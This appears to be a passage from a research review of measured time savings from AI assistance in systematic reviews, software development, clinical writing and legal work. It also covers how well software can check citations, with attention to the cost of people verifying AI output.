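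The largest of these tests took place in six systematic reviews that were already under way. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared having Claude draft the data and a person verify it with having people do all the work, using 63 studies. The models were Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released before 2025. The adjudicators who compared the results didn't know which method had produced them.

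The reviews needed 9,341 items, or about 148 per study.

| Measure | Claude's draft, verified by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of reported items extracted correctly | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted items that were correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors, as a share of all items | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or roughly 17 seconds per item. On this evidence, checking the AI's work was faster than extracting the data by hand, and the finished data was at least as accurate.

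The accuracy advantage is about three fewer wrong items per study, with no clear difference in major errors. The confidence intervals for accuracy don't overlap (90.4% to 91.6% with Claude, 88.3% to 89.6% without), but they are as narrow as if all 9,341 items were independent. Errors probably cluster within papers, for instance when a reviewer misreads a table, which would make the true uncertainty larger. An earlier preprint of the study, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a language model can improve accuracy. The published version concludes more cautiously that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative.

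Omissions were the most common error with both methods. When either method produced a value, it was almost always right, but more than one in ten of the reported items were missing or wrong. A form with a space for every item didn't prevent this. One likely reason is that, as with summaries, looking for omissions can mean reading the whole paper.

The 41-minute figure is less certain than the accuracy figures. Gartlehner and colleagues say that tracking time consistently was difficult and that classifying errors required subjective judgement.

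### Smaller timed studies

Five smaller studies give a better idea of how the time is spent. Gates and colleagues tested ExaCT, a tool older than today's language models. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025) adapted ChatGPT to the task with detailed instructions. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, LEADS, on data from thousands of medical reviews. Their *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (2025) covers TrialMind, an earlier system that uses GPT-4. In the newest study, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) gave infectious disease specialists summaries written by OpenAI's o3.

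| System | People timed | By hand | With the system | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExaCT | 3 | 16.4 minutes per trial | 13.8 minutes | 16% |
| Customised ChatGPT | Not stated | 36 minutes per study | 13.4 minutes | 63% |
| LEADS | 2 | 113.9 seconds per task | 83.3 seconds | 27% |
| TrialMind | 2 | – | – | 63% |
| o3 summaries | 5 | 34.5 minutes per paper | 27.5 minutes | 20% |

The most carefully designed timings come from a test of ExaCT, a data extraction tool. For each of 21 items, such as the sample size or the length of treatment, the tool shows up to five sentences from the paper and highlights the words that seem to contain the answer. Each of three experienced reviewers extracted data from 25 trials by hand, verified a colleague's data for another 25 and used ExaCT on the remaining 25, so nobody used the tool on a trial they had already read. The reviewers timed themselves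 to the nearest five seconds.

Over all 75 trials, ExaCT reduced the first reviewer's time from 21.6 hours to 17.9, a saving of 17%. The second reviewer's check took another 10.7 hours. If that check continues as before, ExaCT saves 11% of the two reviewers' combined time. Dropping the check and relying on one person to correct ExaCT's output would raise the saving to 45%, but Gates and colleagues did not measure how accurate the data would be without it.

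In their study, checking data a human colleague had extracted took 8 minutes per trial, about half as long as extracting it. Correcting ExaCT's output took 84% as long as extracting the data by hand, probably because the tool got fewer than half of the items completely right.

The customised ChatGPT was much faster. It processed a study in 26.6 seconds, and a person then spent 13 minutes reviewing the result. The test covered 20 studies from two reviews, one on methods for tracking substance use and one on wellbeing programmes for people in helping professions. ChatGPT agreed with the human reviewers on about 90% of items. In 18 cases where they disagreed, ChatGPT was right and the person was wrong.

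The LEADS and TrialMind results each come from two people. In the LEADS study, each person completed 360 tasks on 90 papers, half of them with the model's output, and recorded their own times. Accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. In the TrialMind study, each person extracted data from five papers by hand and corrected TrialMind's output for five others. Accuracy rose by 23.5% in relative terms. With so few papers, a couple of long ones in the manual group could explain much of the time saved.

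The o3 study was a randomised trial in which software recorded the times, but its result is uncertain. Five specialists completed 20 tasks on papers about mpox, nine with a summary and 11 without. After adjusting for differences between people and papers, Ishikane and colleagues estimated that the summaries saved 7.9 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.5 minutes to a saving of 17.3. The summary could help with only part of the task, because the specialists also had to assess each paper and propose a clinical action themselves. Some of the saving may have come from translation, because the specialists were native Japanese speakers reading papers in English and o3 wrote its summaries in Japanese. However, specialists without a summary could use translation software.

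### Why a flawed draft can still save time

ExaCT saved time despite getting most items at least partly wrong. Gates and colleagues explain that it often led reviewers to the right part of the paper, even when they had to add or change the data.

LEADS seems to have helped in the same way. When annotators checked a sample of its output, only 66% of study characteristics and 57% of trial results were correct. The two researchers who used it still worked faster and more accurately than they did without it. They said they had to check the output, but it helped them find the relevant information quickly, whereas working by hand meant reading the whole paper.

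In these tests, reviewers didn't have to start over when the draft contained an error, whereas the *GDPval* calculation assumed they would. When a draft gives a wrong number from the right table, the reviewer still knows which table to read. A draft that says an item is missing gives no such help, because it doesn't point to a place in the paper.

The customised ChatGPT's most common error was marking an item as "not specified" when the information was in the paper, which it did often. ExaCT also missed information. It found the time at which researchers measured secondary outcomes in only 43% of the trials that reported it. A reviewer who checks only the filled cells will work quickly but miss all of these omissions.

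### Which items need the most checking?

A study's results are usually harder to extract than its design. In its tests on immunotherapy reviews, TrialMind was correct on 95% of items about study design, 74% about participants and 42% about results. The customised ChatGPT agreed with human reviewers on 91% of study characteristics but only 78% of statistical results in the review that included both.

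Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data extractions using a large language model (Elicit) and human reviewers*, found a similar pattern with Elicit, a commercial AI research assistant. They compared seven kinds of information extracted from 20 trials by Elicit and a human reviewer. Elicit's output directly deviated from the reviewer's in 4.3% of cases and only partly matched it in 45.7%. For study design, Elicit gave more information than the reviewer in every trial. For the effects of the intervention, 95% of its answers only partly matched the reviewer's and tended to be less detailed. A checker would therefore spend much more time completing answers than correcting contradictions.

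A design such as "randomised controlled trial" often appears explicitly in the abstract. A result may be in a table with several groups, dates and outcomes, and the reviewer may have to convert it before combining it with other results. TrialMind sometimes confused "overall response" with "complete response", two different measures of how well a cancer treatment worked. Another typical error is to extract the paper's total number of people who received a treatment when the review covers only those with one type of lung cancer, whose results the paper reports later.

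Invented values were much rarer. Of 76 errors Wang and colleagues classified in TrialMind's extraction of results, 36 were inaccurate values, 27 were failures to extract anything, 10 involved data missing from the text the system received, and 3 were hallucinations. The customised ChatGPT also tended to take information from the wrong part of a paper rather than make it up, sometimes reporting the number of participants at the start of a study as the number at follow-up.

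AI extraction may save the most time on the items that need the most checking. LEADS saved the least time on study characteristics, which people could find quickly in the abstract, and much more on trial results. A quick look may therefore be enough for the study design, leaving the checker more time for the results and the empty cells.

### Work that the timings leave out

Most of the smaller studies started timing after somebody had prepared the AI system. Sercombe and colleagues went through five versions of their instructions and tested the changes on other papers, but their 13.4 minutes covers only running ChatGPT and reviewing its output. If the preparation had taken ten hours, saving 22.6 minutes per study would have made up for it after 27 studies, and their test included 20. A team that reuses the instructions in later reviews could spread the preparation time over more studies,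 but a new form may need new instructions.

Ishikane and colleagues generated all their summaries before the trial began. They note that setting up such a system takes some skill in programming and prompt writing. The ExaCT timings began when the reviewer opened the tool's form, after the paper had been uploaded. In the LEADS study, the researchers recorded the time they spent on each task, and those times exclude training the model. That exclusion is reasonable for users of a finished product, who don't have to train the model themselves.

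Gartlehner and colleagues report the time saved as a single median, so it's unclear how much time went to prompting and how much to verification. But they ran their test in real reviews, which makes it more convincing than a test on a few selected papers.

Resolving disagreements can also take time. Sercombe and colleagues suggest that a team without a second person could use their tool as the second extractor. Someone would then have to settle every disagreement between the person and the tool. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, the two methods disagreed on 22.8% of items, or about 34 per study. At one minute each, settling them would take 34 minutes, most of the 41 minutes saved. Some of these disagreements must have been harmless, since the two methods' error rates add up to only 20%, but someone would still have to check them to find out which.

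### Does light checking explain the largest savings?

The saving of more than 90% comes from a study of patient records in which the check was very brief. Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, used Microsoft Copilot to find pain and improvement scores for 26 people who had received radiation therapy for arthritis. Two people had independently extracted the same scores and settled their differences, which took about 30 minutes per patient. Copilot took two to three minutes per patient, plus "a few s of oversight".

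The records contained about 90,000 words, or roughly 3,500 per patient, so nobody could have reread them in a few seconds, though a person could glance at the snippet of text Copilot supplied with each score. Copilot's scores matched the human ones in 121 of 130 cases, and none of the differences was large. But Schwartz and colleagues analysed Copilot's scores without correcting them, so the short times don't include finding and fixing the nine mismatches. The study therefore compares the time for careful work by two people with the time for a nearly unchecked AI draft.

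Light checking is a less convincing explanation for the two savings of 63%. Reviewing the customised ChatGPT's output took 13 minutes, which is long enough for a real check. However, that was only 36% of the time needed by hand, compared with 49% for checking a human colleague's work in the ExaCT study. Sercombe and colleagues measured the accuracy of ChatGPT's draft but not of the data after review, so it isn't clear how many errors the reviewers caught. The review may also have been quick because the reviewers already knew the papers from extracting the data by hand, but Sercombe and colleagues don't say whether the same people did both.

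With TrialMind, the two participants worked faster and more accurately, which would be unlikely if they had simply accepted its output. The same is true of LEADS. Both studies are too small to show how much time a typical reviewer would save, but they suggest that reviewers can save time and still check the output.

### From "weeks to hours"

Researchers report much larger savings when they count the AI's time but not the time people spend checking its work. On 3 December 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* reported that AI could make reviews nearly 20 times faster, though people would still need to oversee it. The figure and the universities involved match those in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), a study led from Oxford and Imperial College London.

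AgentSLR is a system that screens papers and extracts data about infectious diseases. For an average disease, it screened 9,132 titles and abstracts, read 1,102 full papers and extracted data from 395 of them. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, this took 20 hours. The system's developers estimated that people would need 385 hours, 19.3 times as long. Neither number includes time for people to check the output. The comparison also excludes the final statistical analysis and the writing of the review.

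If people reviewed the data from all 395 papers at 13 minutes each, as in the customised ChatGPT study, checking would take roughly 86 hours. The review would then need about 4.5 times less human labour than doing it by hand, rather than 19 times less. Rereading the 707 full papers that the system excluded, at the four minutes each that the researchers assume for a person, would add another 47 hours, making the work about three times faster than by hand. This estimate doesn't include checking the 8,000 or so records that the system rejected from their titles and abstracts.

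The output needs checking. The fully automated screening found only 81% of the papers that experts had included, compared with 92% when people screened the abstracts first. For data extraction, the researchers tested five models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.2. They scored each model with F1, which combines the share of the experts' data that the model recovered with the share of its own data that was right. No model averaged more than 0.67 out of a possible 1. Six epidemiologists who reviewed some of the output found it a useful starting point and said irrelevant entries were usually easy to spot. But the system sometimes failed to distinguish a paper's own findings from earlier work cited in the paper. The researchers say future studies should directly measure how much the system helps people.

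Most earlier evidence on time savings in reviews concerns screening. Abogunrin and colleagues found 25 studies published up to November 2023, and 17 of them reported that automation cut the time by more than half. In one of the studies, an AI tool saved 3.3 hours in screening 487 records, but people needed two extra hours to check its exclusions and decide unclear cases. If the 3.3 hours doesn't already allow for this, the net saving was 1.3 hours. More recently, clinicians using LEADS took 449 seconds to choose 10 papers from a list of 30, compared with 580 seconds without it, and found slightly more of the right ones. Real reviews often involve thousands of records.

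### Newer models, but few newer timings

Newer models can produce good drafts quickly. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on extracting the same 384 items for orthopaedic reviews. At least one model was completely correct on 95.1% of the items. GPT-5.2 took 27 minutes and Gemini took 36, and each cost less than two dollars. These times, like AgentSLR's, don't include any human work. A reviewer who sees two different answers still has to open the paper to find out which is right, and gets no warning if both models give the same wrong answer.

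A planned trial of Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, will test accuracy more thoroughly. According to the protocol, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, one pair of people will extract and verify data from 100 trials involving children. In a second pair, one person will prompt Claude and the other will verify its output. A senior colleague who doesn't know which pair produced which data will resolve differences between them. Items on which the pairs agree will count as correct without a further check, so the trial could miss errors that both make. The protocol lists agreement, accuracy and several related measures as outcomes, but not time, so the results won't show whether the second pair finished sooner.

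Cochrane's CESAR project is set up so that researchers can add a new AI tool without starting a new study. Tahmasebi and colleagues explain that it borrows the design of an adaptive drug trial, in which several treatments share one control group and researchers can add or drop treatments as the trial continues. They argue that reviewers need this kind of test under real working conditions because the existing evidence is scattered across small studies of individual tools. In a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments or guidelines, 89% had used an automation tool. The main obstacle to using such tools was that people didn't know enough about how well they worked.

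## Does AI help speed up experts in software, medicine and law?

AI's effect on speed varies more among developers, doctors and lawyers, whose work is less uniform, than in data extraction, where a form tells the reviewer exactly what to look for. Experienced developers took 19% longer with AI in one trial, while law students in another reported needing up to 37% less time. The most useful of these studies measure time on task, the total human time from starting a piece of work to finishing it, including checking and correction.

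### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, ran the trial that found the slowdown (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, where the code is public. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.

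The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in the first half of 2025. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, although the developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. The estimate adjusts for the tasks assigned to AI being slightly harder by chance. Without that adjustment, the difference was 34%.

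The developers described the tasks before knowing whether they could use AI, so they couldn't make AI look faster by choosing easier work for it. Studies that count lines of code or finished changes can more easily overstate AI's benefit, since AI may lead people to write longer code or split the same work into smaller pieces. The times also include revisions made after a colleague reviewed the code, so a developer couldn't appear faster by submitting a poor draft and fixing it later.

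Checking the AI's output explains part of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of developers at work in steps of about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. If a task takes 100 minutes unaided and 119 with AI, that is about 11 minutes of review and 5 of waiting. Without the review, the task would still take about 108 minutes. However, some checking probably falls under other labels, such as testing and debugging.

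Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. Developers still spend time prompting for, reading and perhaps testing the suggestions they reject. One developer spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem before discarding the result and doing the work by hand.

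Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help.
- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex, with more than a million lines of code on average.
- The AI's output was often unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay.

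The evidence was unclear on ten other possible causes, including that developers may have accepted slower work because it took less effort. Becker and colleagues found evidence against the remaining six, including developers' unfamiliarity with the code editor. They warn that the trial was too small to give firm answers about individual causes.

### Why the follow-up cannot give a reliable figure

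METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | When the work began | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
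| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The newer estimates suggest that AI saves time, but both confidence intervals include no change. The intervals also don't account for who took part. Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so an experiment that assigns half the tasks to unaided work will lose them, and they are probably the ones who expect AI to help most.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Suppose this developer has one such task and another that takes two hours either way. AI reduces the total from 22 hours to four, but if the developer submits only the second task, the experiment will show no saving.

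Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the unaided tasks. If people abandon the unaided tasks that turn out to be slow, the finished ones make unaided work look faster than it is. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to do tedious work by hand.

For these reasons, METR thinks the results probably understate the time saved. It thinks AI likely helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much more. Task times had also become harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, or used several agents at once, so they couldn't easily say how long they had spent on one task.

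Neither the 19% slowdown nor the 18% time saving is a reliable estimate of AI's current effect on experienced developers. The first is a reasonable measurement of tools that are now old, and the second comes from an experiment whose designers don't trust it.

### What happens to review when output doubles

Developers can also produce more code than their colleagues have time to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the developer merges them into the product.

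The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of the increase. By comparing developers with coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI had increased output by about 46%. They found little sign that people had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the typical pull request became larger.

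Pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and because the total had also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human reviews also appear to have become less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The amount of code to review doubled, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may read code carefully and approve it without commenting, so this doesn't prove that they stopped checking.

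Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. That time includes waiting, so the 20% doesn't show that reviewers spent 20% longer reviewing each one. The company's labels may also have been more common on complicated changes.

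The lighter review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, which made it unusually favourable for AI.

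Public projects show a similar pattern, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a small number of very productive people may account for most of the gap.

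These studies show a weakness in measuring only the author's time. If a developer saves an hour and a colleague spends 40 extra minutes on review, the team has saved 20 minutes. If the colleague approves the change without reading it, the team appears to save the full hour only because the review was skipped.

### Drafts of clinical documents

A doctor who writes from a patient's record has the source open, which makes checking an AI draft easier. Even so, the time savings have been small or uncertain.

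*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025. Seventeen eye doctors prepared a discharge summary, which describes the hospital stay, and a referral for each of six simulated patients. Eight doctors reviewed and edited drafts from CocktailAI, a tool that used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The other nine filled in the same templates themselves. Software timed both groups.

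Summaries took 59 seconds less with AI drafts, and referrals took 53 seconds more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The interval for summaries runs from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost, and the interval for referrals runs from 7 seconds saved to 113 seconds lost. If both estimates are accurate, they nearly cancel out, saving about six seconds per patient.

The results for summaries and referrals may point in opposite directions because the tasks differ in length. Without AI, a summary took about seven and a half minutes and a referral less than three. The doctors also wrote the summary first, so they already knew the patient's record when they reached the referral. An AI draft could save little writing at that point, but they still had to read it.

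Both differences were statistically significant in a second analysis, but it treated every document as independent. The 48 AI-assisted summaries came from only eight people, and one slow writer affects six of them. The main analysis accounts for this, so its wider intervals are more trustworthy.

Experts who didn't know how each document had been written rated the edited drafts higher than the doctors' own documents on most aspects of quality. Unedited drafts were the fastest to produce but had the lowest quality. A hospital might therefore want the tool even if it saves no time, as long as doctors edit the drafts. The department that ran the trial had helped develop CocktailAI, which is a reason to replicate the trial elsewhere.

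Doctors at a Dutch hospital saved time on writing but spent it on reading. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians who sent 919 replies to patients between March and June 2024. GPT-4 drafted a reply to each message, and the clinician could start from the draft or from a blank page. The table shows median times, so the first two columns don't add up to the third.

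| How the clinician replied | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Started from the draft but replaced most of it | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |
| Kept at least a tenth of the draft's wording | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |

Clinicians who kept some of the draft wrote faster than those who started from a blank page, but they spent longer reading first, and the total times were not significantly different. Clinicians took longest when they started from the draft and then replaced nearly all of it, which happened in 302 of the 529 replies that began with a draft.

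This was not a randomised trial, so clinicians may have chosen the draft for messages that were harder to answer. Replies that kept some of the draft were also longer, at 54 words compared with 34. Replies started from a blank page weren't fully unaided, because the draft appeared on screen before the clinician chose, and reading it may have added time.

AI saved more time in a small trial at the Mayo Clinic. Flow cytometry is a laboratory method for counting different types of cell. The clinic uses it in a test that produces 34 results describing a patient's immune system, and a pathologist then writes a report explaining them. In *Enhancing Clinical Workflow Efficiency in Flow Cytometry Reporting with LLMs*, Tavolara, Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on thousands of past reports and used it to draft new ones. In a timed trial of 20 reports, the drafts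 reduced the average time to finish a report by 29%.

Only one pathologist took part, so the time saved may not apply to anyone else. The task also suits AI drafts unusually well, because the results fit in one short list, the reports follow a standard pattern, and the pathologist can check a phrase such as "mildly decreased" against a single number. Checking a claim in a research report usually takes longer, even with a link to the right page.

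### Legal work

Lawyers have strong reasons to check AI output, because a court may notice if they cite a case that doesn't exist. The earlier tests of legal research tools found that even those with access to real cases hallucinated at least 17% of the time. Trials of AI for legal work have nevertheless reported large time savings.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial, in which law students did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with AI, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

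Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, then tested two newer tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, which retrieved legal sources and used them in its answers. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), 127 law students took part. The six assignments included a persuasive letter, an analysis of a legal complaint and a non-disclosure agreement. Every student did some assignments with each tool and some without AI.

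Vincent AI and o1-preview each reduced the time for five of the six assignments, Vincent AI by 14% to 37% and o1-preview by 12% to 28%. Law professors also gave the AI-assisted work higher marks for overall quality on four assignments. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three assignments. The evidence on accuracy was mixed.

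The trial's productivity figures are much larger and are easy to mistake for time savings. The *AI-Powered Lawyering* working paper reported gains of 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview, while the published version's abstract reports significant gains of 50% to 130%. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), defines productivity as the quality score divided by the minutes taken. By that measure, a student whose work is 20% better and takes 25% less time is 60% more productive.

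Even on that definition, the highest figures are surprising. The largest reported improvements with o1-preview were 28% higher quality and 28% less time, which together would raise productivity by 78%, not 140%. A few very short times may have raised the average. A student who reports spending 20 minutes on a task that usually takes 100 counts as five times as productive if the quality is the same. The time reductions are a better guide to how much work AI saved.

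It is unclear how much citation checking those times include. The registration defines time as the number of minutes a student reported needing to complete a task, so any checking before submission should count. But it doesn't mention requiring students to check citations or separately recording how long that took. The submitted work contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent AI, and the working paper says students using Vincent AI produced about as many as those without AI. At least some o1-preview users evidently hadn't checked everything, and they would probably have saved less time if they had.

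The participants were also students rather than practising lawyers. An experienced lawyer may find errors faster, but would need less time to do the work without AI.

### The gap between perceived and measured speed

In METR's first trial, developers took about 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. Yet after months of using it on real work, they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%. Experts who only read a description of the trial were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

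Poor timekeeping doesn't explain the error, because the researchers calculated the slowdown from times the developers reported. Savings are hard to estimate because a person has to know how long the same task would have taken without AI, and they can't find out by repeating it, since they have already learned how to do it. Random assignment solves this problem by comparing many tasks done with AI to many done without it.

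This makes the legal trial's self-reported minutes better evidence than a survey about savings. The students reported how long a task took, and the researchers calculated the difference. But the students knew when they were using AI, so their expectations could have influenced the times they reported. The software timings in the Kyoto trial avoid that problem.

People may also mistake ease for speed. Some developers told METR that working with AI took less effort, and time can seem to pass faster when work is easier. The clinicians in the Dutch study chose the draft for 58% of replies even though it didn't save time. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have reduced mental effort or helped with tone, but didn't measure either.

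Another problem is that AI changes which tasks people do. In May 2026, METR distinguished AI's effect on people's old tasks, on their new tasks and on the value of their work. Suppose a researcher uses an assistant to review a neighbouring field that would have taken a month to read. The assistant hasn't saved a month, because the researcher wouldn't have done the review without it. In a separate survey in May 2026, 349 technical workers typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was that large.

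Surveys by AI vendors about checking time call for at least as much caution. Workers who say they spend five hours a week checking AI output are relying on memory, and may not agree on whether rewriting a draft counts as checking. The vendors also have a stake in the result, because a low figure helps sell AI tools and a high one helps sell checking software. Such a survey can show that people find checking a burden, but it can't show whether AI saves time overall unless somebody also measures how long the same work takes without AI.

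### What carries over to reading literature

AI slowed the developers in METR's study more on tasks they knew well and on those for which they needed little outside information. One developer estimated that AI had saved three hours on an unfamiliar task. AI can probably save researchers more time outside their own specialty, too. But someone new to a field is also slower to check the answer and more likely to miss an error.

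Short tasks also leave little time to save, as with the referrals in Kyoto. The Dutch results show that even a useless answer takes up time, because the reader has to read it before rejecting it.

The size of the savings carries over less well to literature research. Much of the time AI saved in clinical and legal work was probably writing time, and a researcher who only wants to know what the literature says doesn't have to write anything.

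Developers can also check code by running its tests, and if a change fails later, the team can reverse it. A literature report has no such test, so a misstated trial result may remain until someone checks it against the paper. The stable number of reversals in He and colleagues' study is therefore weak support for checking fewer claims in a research report.

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested reading more directly in *Building a Better Lawyer*. They asked 206 law students to find information in legal complaints and judge how good the complaints were. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw passages AI had highlighted in the complaint, some saw both, and some had no help.

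Highlighting reduced the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. The summary alone made no difference, and students who had both were faster than those with no help but slower than those with highlighting alone. A one-sentence summary couldn't answer most questions about the complaint, so students had to read the document as well as the summary. A longer summary might have helped more, but it would have contained more claims to check. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software and was using the AI model commercially.

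Highlighting can also make summaries faster to check. Nielsen and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Norkute and others in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. When the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the model, the average checking time fell from 148 seconds to 83. Highlighting words because they also appeared in the summary didn't save time. The exact saving is uncertain because only two people took part. In both studies, though, AI saved time by directing people to parts of the source they still had to read.

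## Can software take over the checking?

Highlighting still leaves the reading to a person. Software could also judge claims itself, which would save the user nearly all the checking time on any claim it could judge reliably. Its reliability depends on what the check has to establish.

*Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 1980 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that later papers widely cited as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction. A database lookup can confirm that the letter exists. A checker has to compare the claim with the letter's text to judge whether the letter supports it, and also needs the rest of the evidence on opioids to judge whether the claim is true. Software does the lookup fairly well but makes many more mistakes when judging support or truth.

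### Looking up a reference

A lookup tool first splits a reference into its title, authors, year and other details. CiteVerifier, which Xu and colleagues built for *GHOSTCITE*, then searches for the title in its saved results, in academic databases and finally on the open web. If it finds nothing, a language model splits the reference again, in case the first attempt garbled the title, and the tool repeats the search. CiteVerifier accepts a reference if the closest title it finds is more than 90% similar, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title. It compares only titles, so a real title with invented authors can pass.

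A failed lookup is harder to interpret than a successful one, because every database has gaps. Academic indexes, for example, don't hold American court decisions, so failing to find a case there is no evidence that the case is fabricated. The lookup tool in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) was right 97% of the time when it labelled a reference as existing and 88% when it labelled one as fabricated. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a second check found that 8 of 75 rejected references were real. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* compared about 41,000 citations with five databases and had to leave 35% undecided.

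A flag is also less reliable when fewer of the references are bad. CiteVerifier's rejections were nearly always right for references written by language models, about half of which were fabricated. They were right much less often when Xu and colleagues ran the tool on 2.2 million references from published papers on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530, which 16 research assistants spent about a month checking by hand. Of these, 29% were invalid, 51% were valid references that the tool had failed to match, and 19% were websites or other non-academic sources. Messy text from PDF files probably caused some of the false alarms, but the main difference is that published papers contain far fewer bad references.

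Xu and colleagues also checked 400 of the references that had passed and found no invalid ones. By the earlier formula for clean checks, up to 0.75% of the passed references, or about 16,000, could still be invalid, compared with the 739 invalid ones they found.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a hypothetical software checker examines 1,000 references, 10 of which are fabricated. If it flags 90% of the fabricated references and 5% of the valid ones, it raises about 58 flags, of which nine are correct. At two minutes a flag, a person can review them in about two hours, compared with 33 hours to check every reference, but one fabricated reference gets through.

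The checker saves most of the work even though more than four in five of its flags are wrong. The saving depends mainly on its false alarm rate. Catching all ten fabricated references would add only two minutes to the review, while flagging 10% of the valid references instead of 5% would add about 100 minutes.

Flags on an AI assistant's references are more likely to be correct because more of those references are fabricated. Topaz and colleagues found fabrication rates from 10% to 98% in models without search. At a 10% rate, the same checker would flag 135 of 1,000 references, 90 of them correctly.

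### Can a language model judge references?

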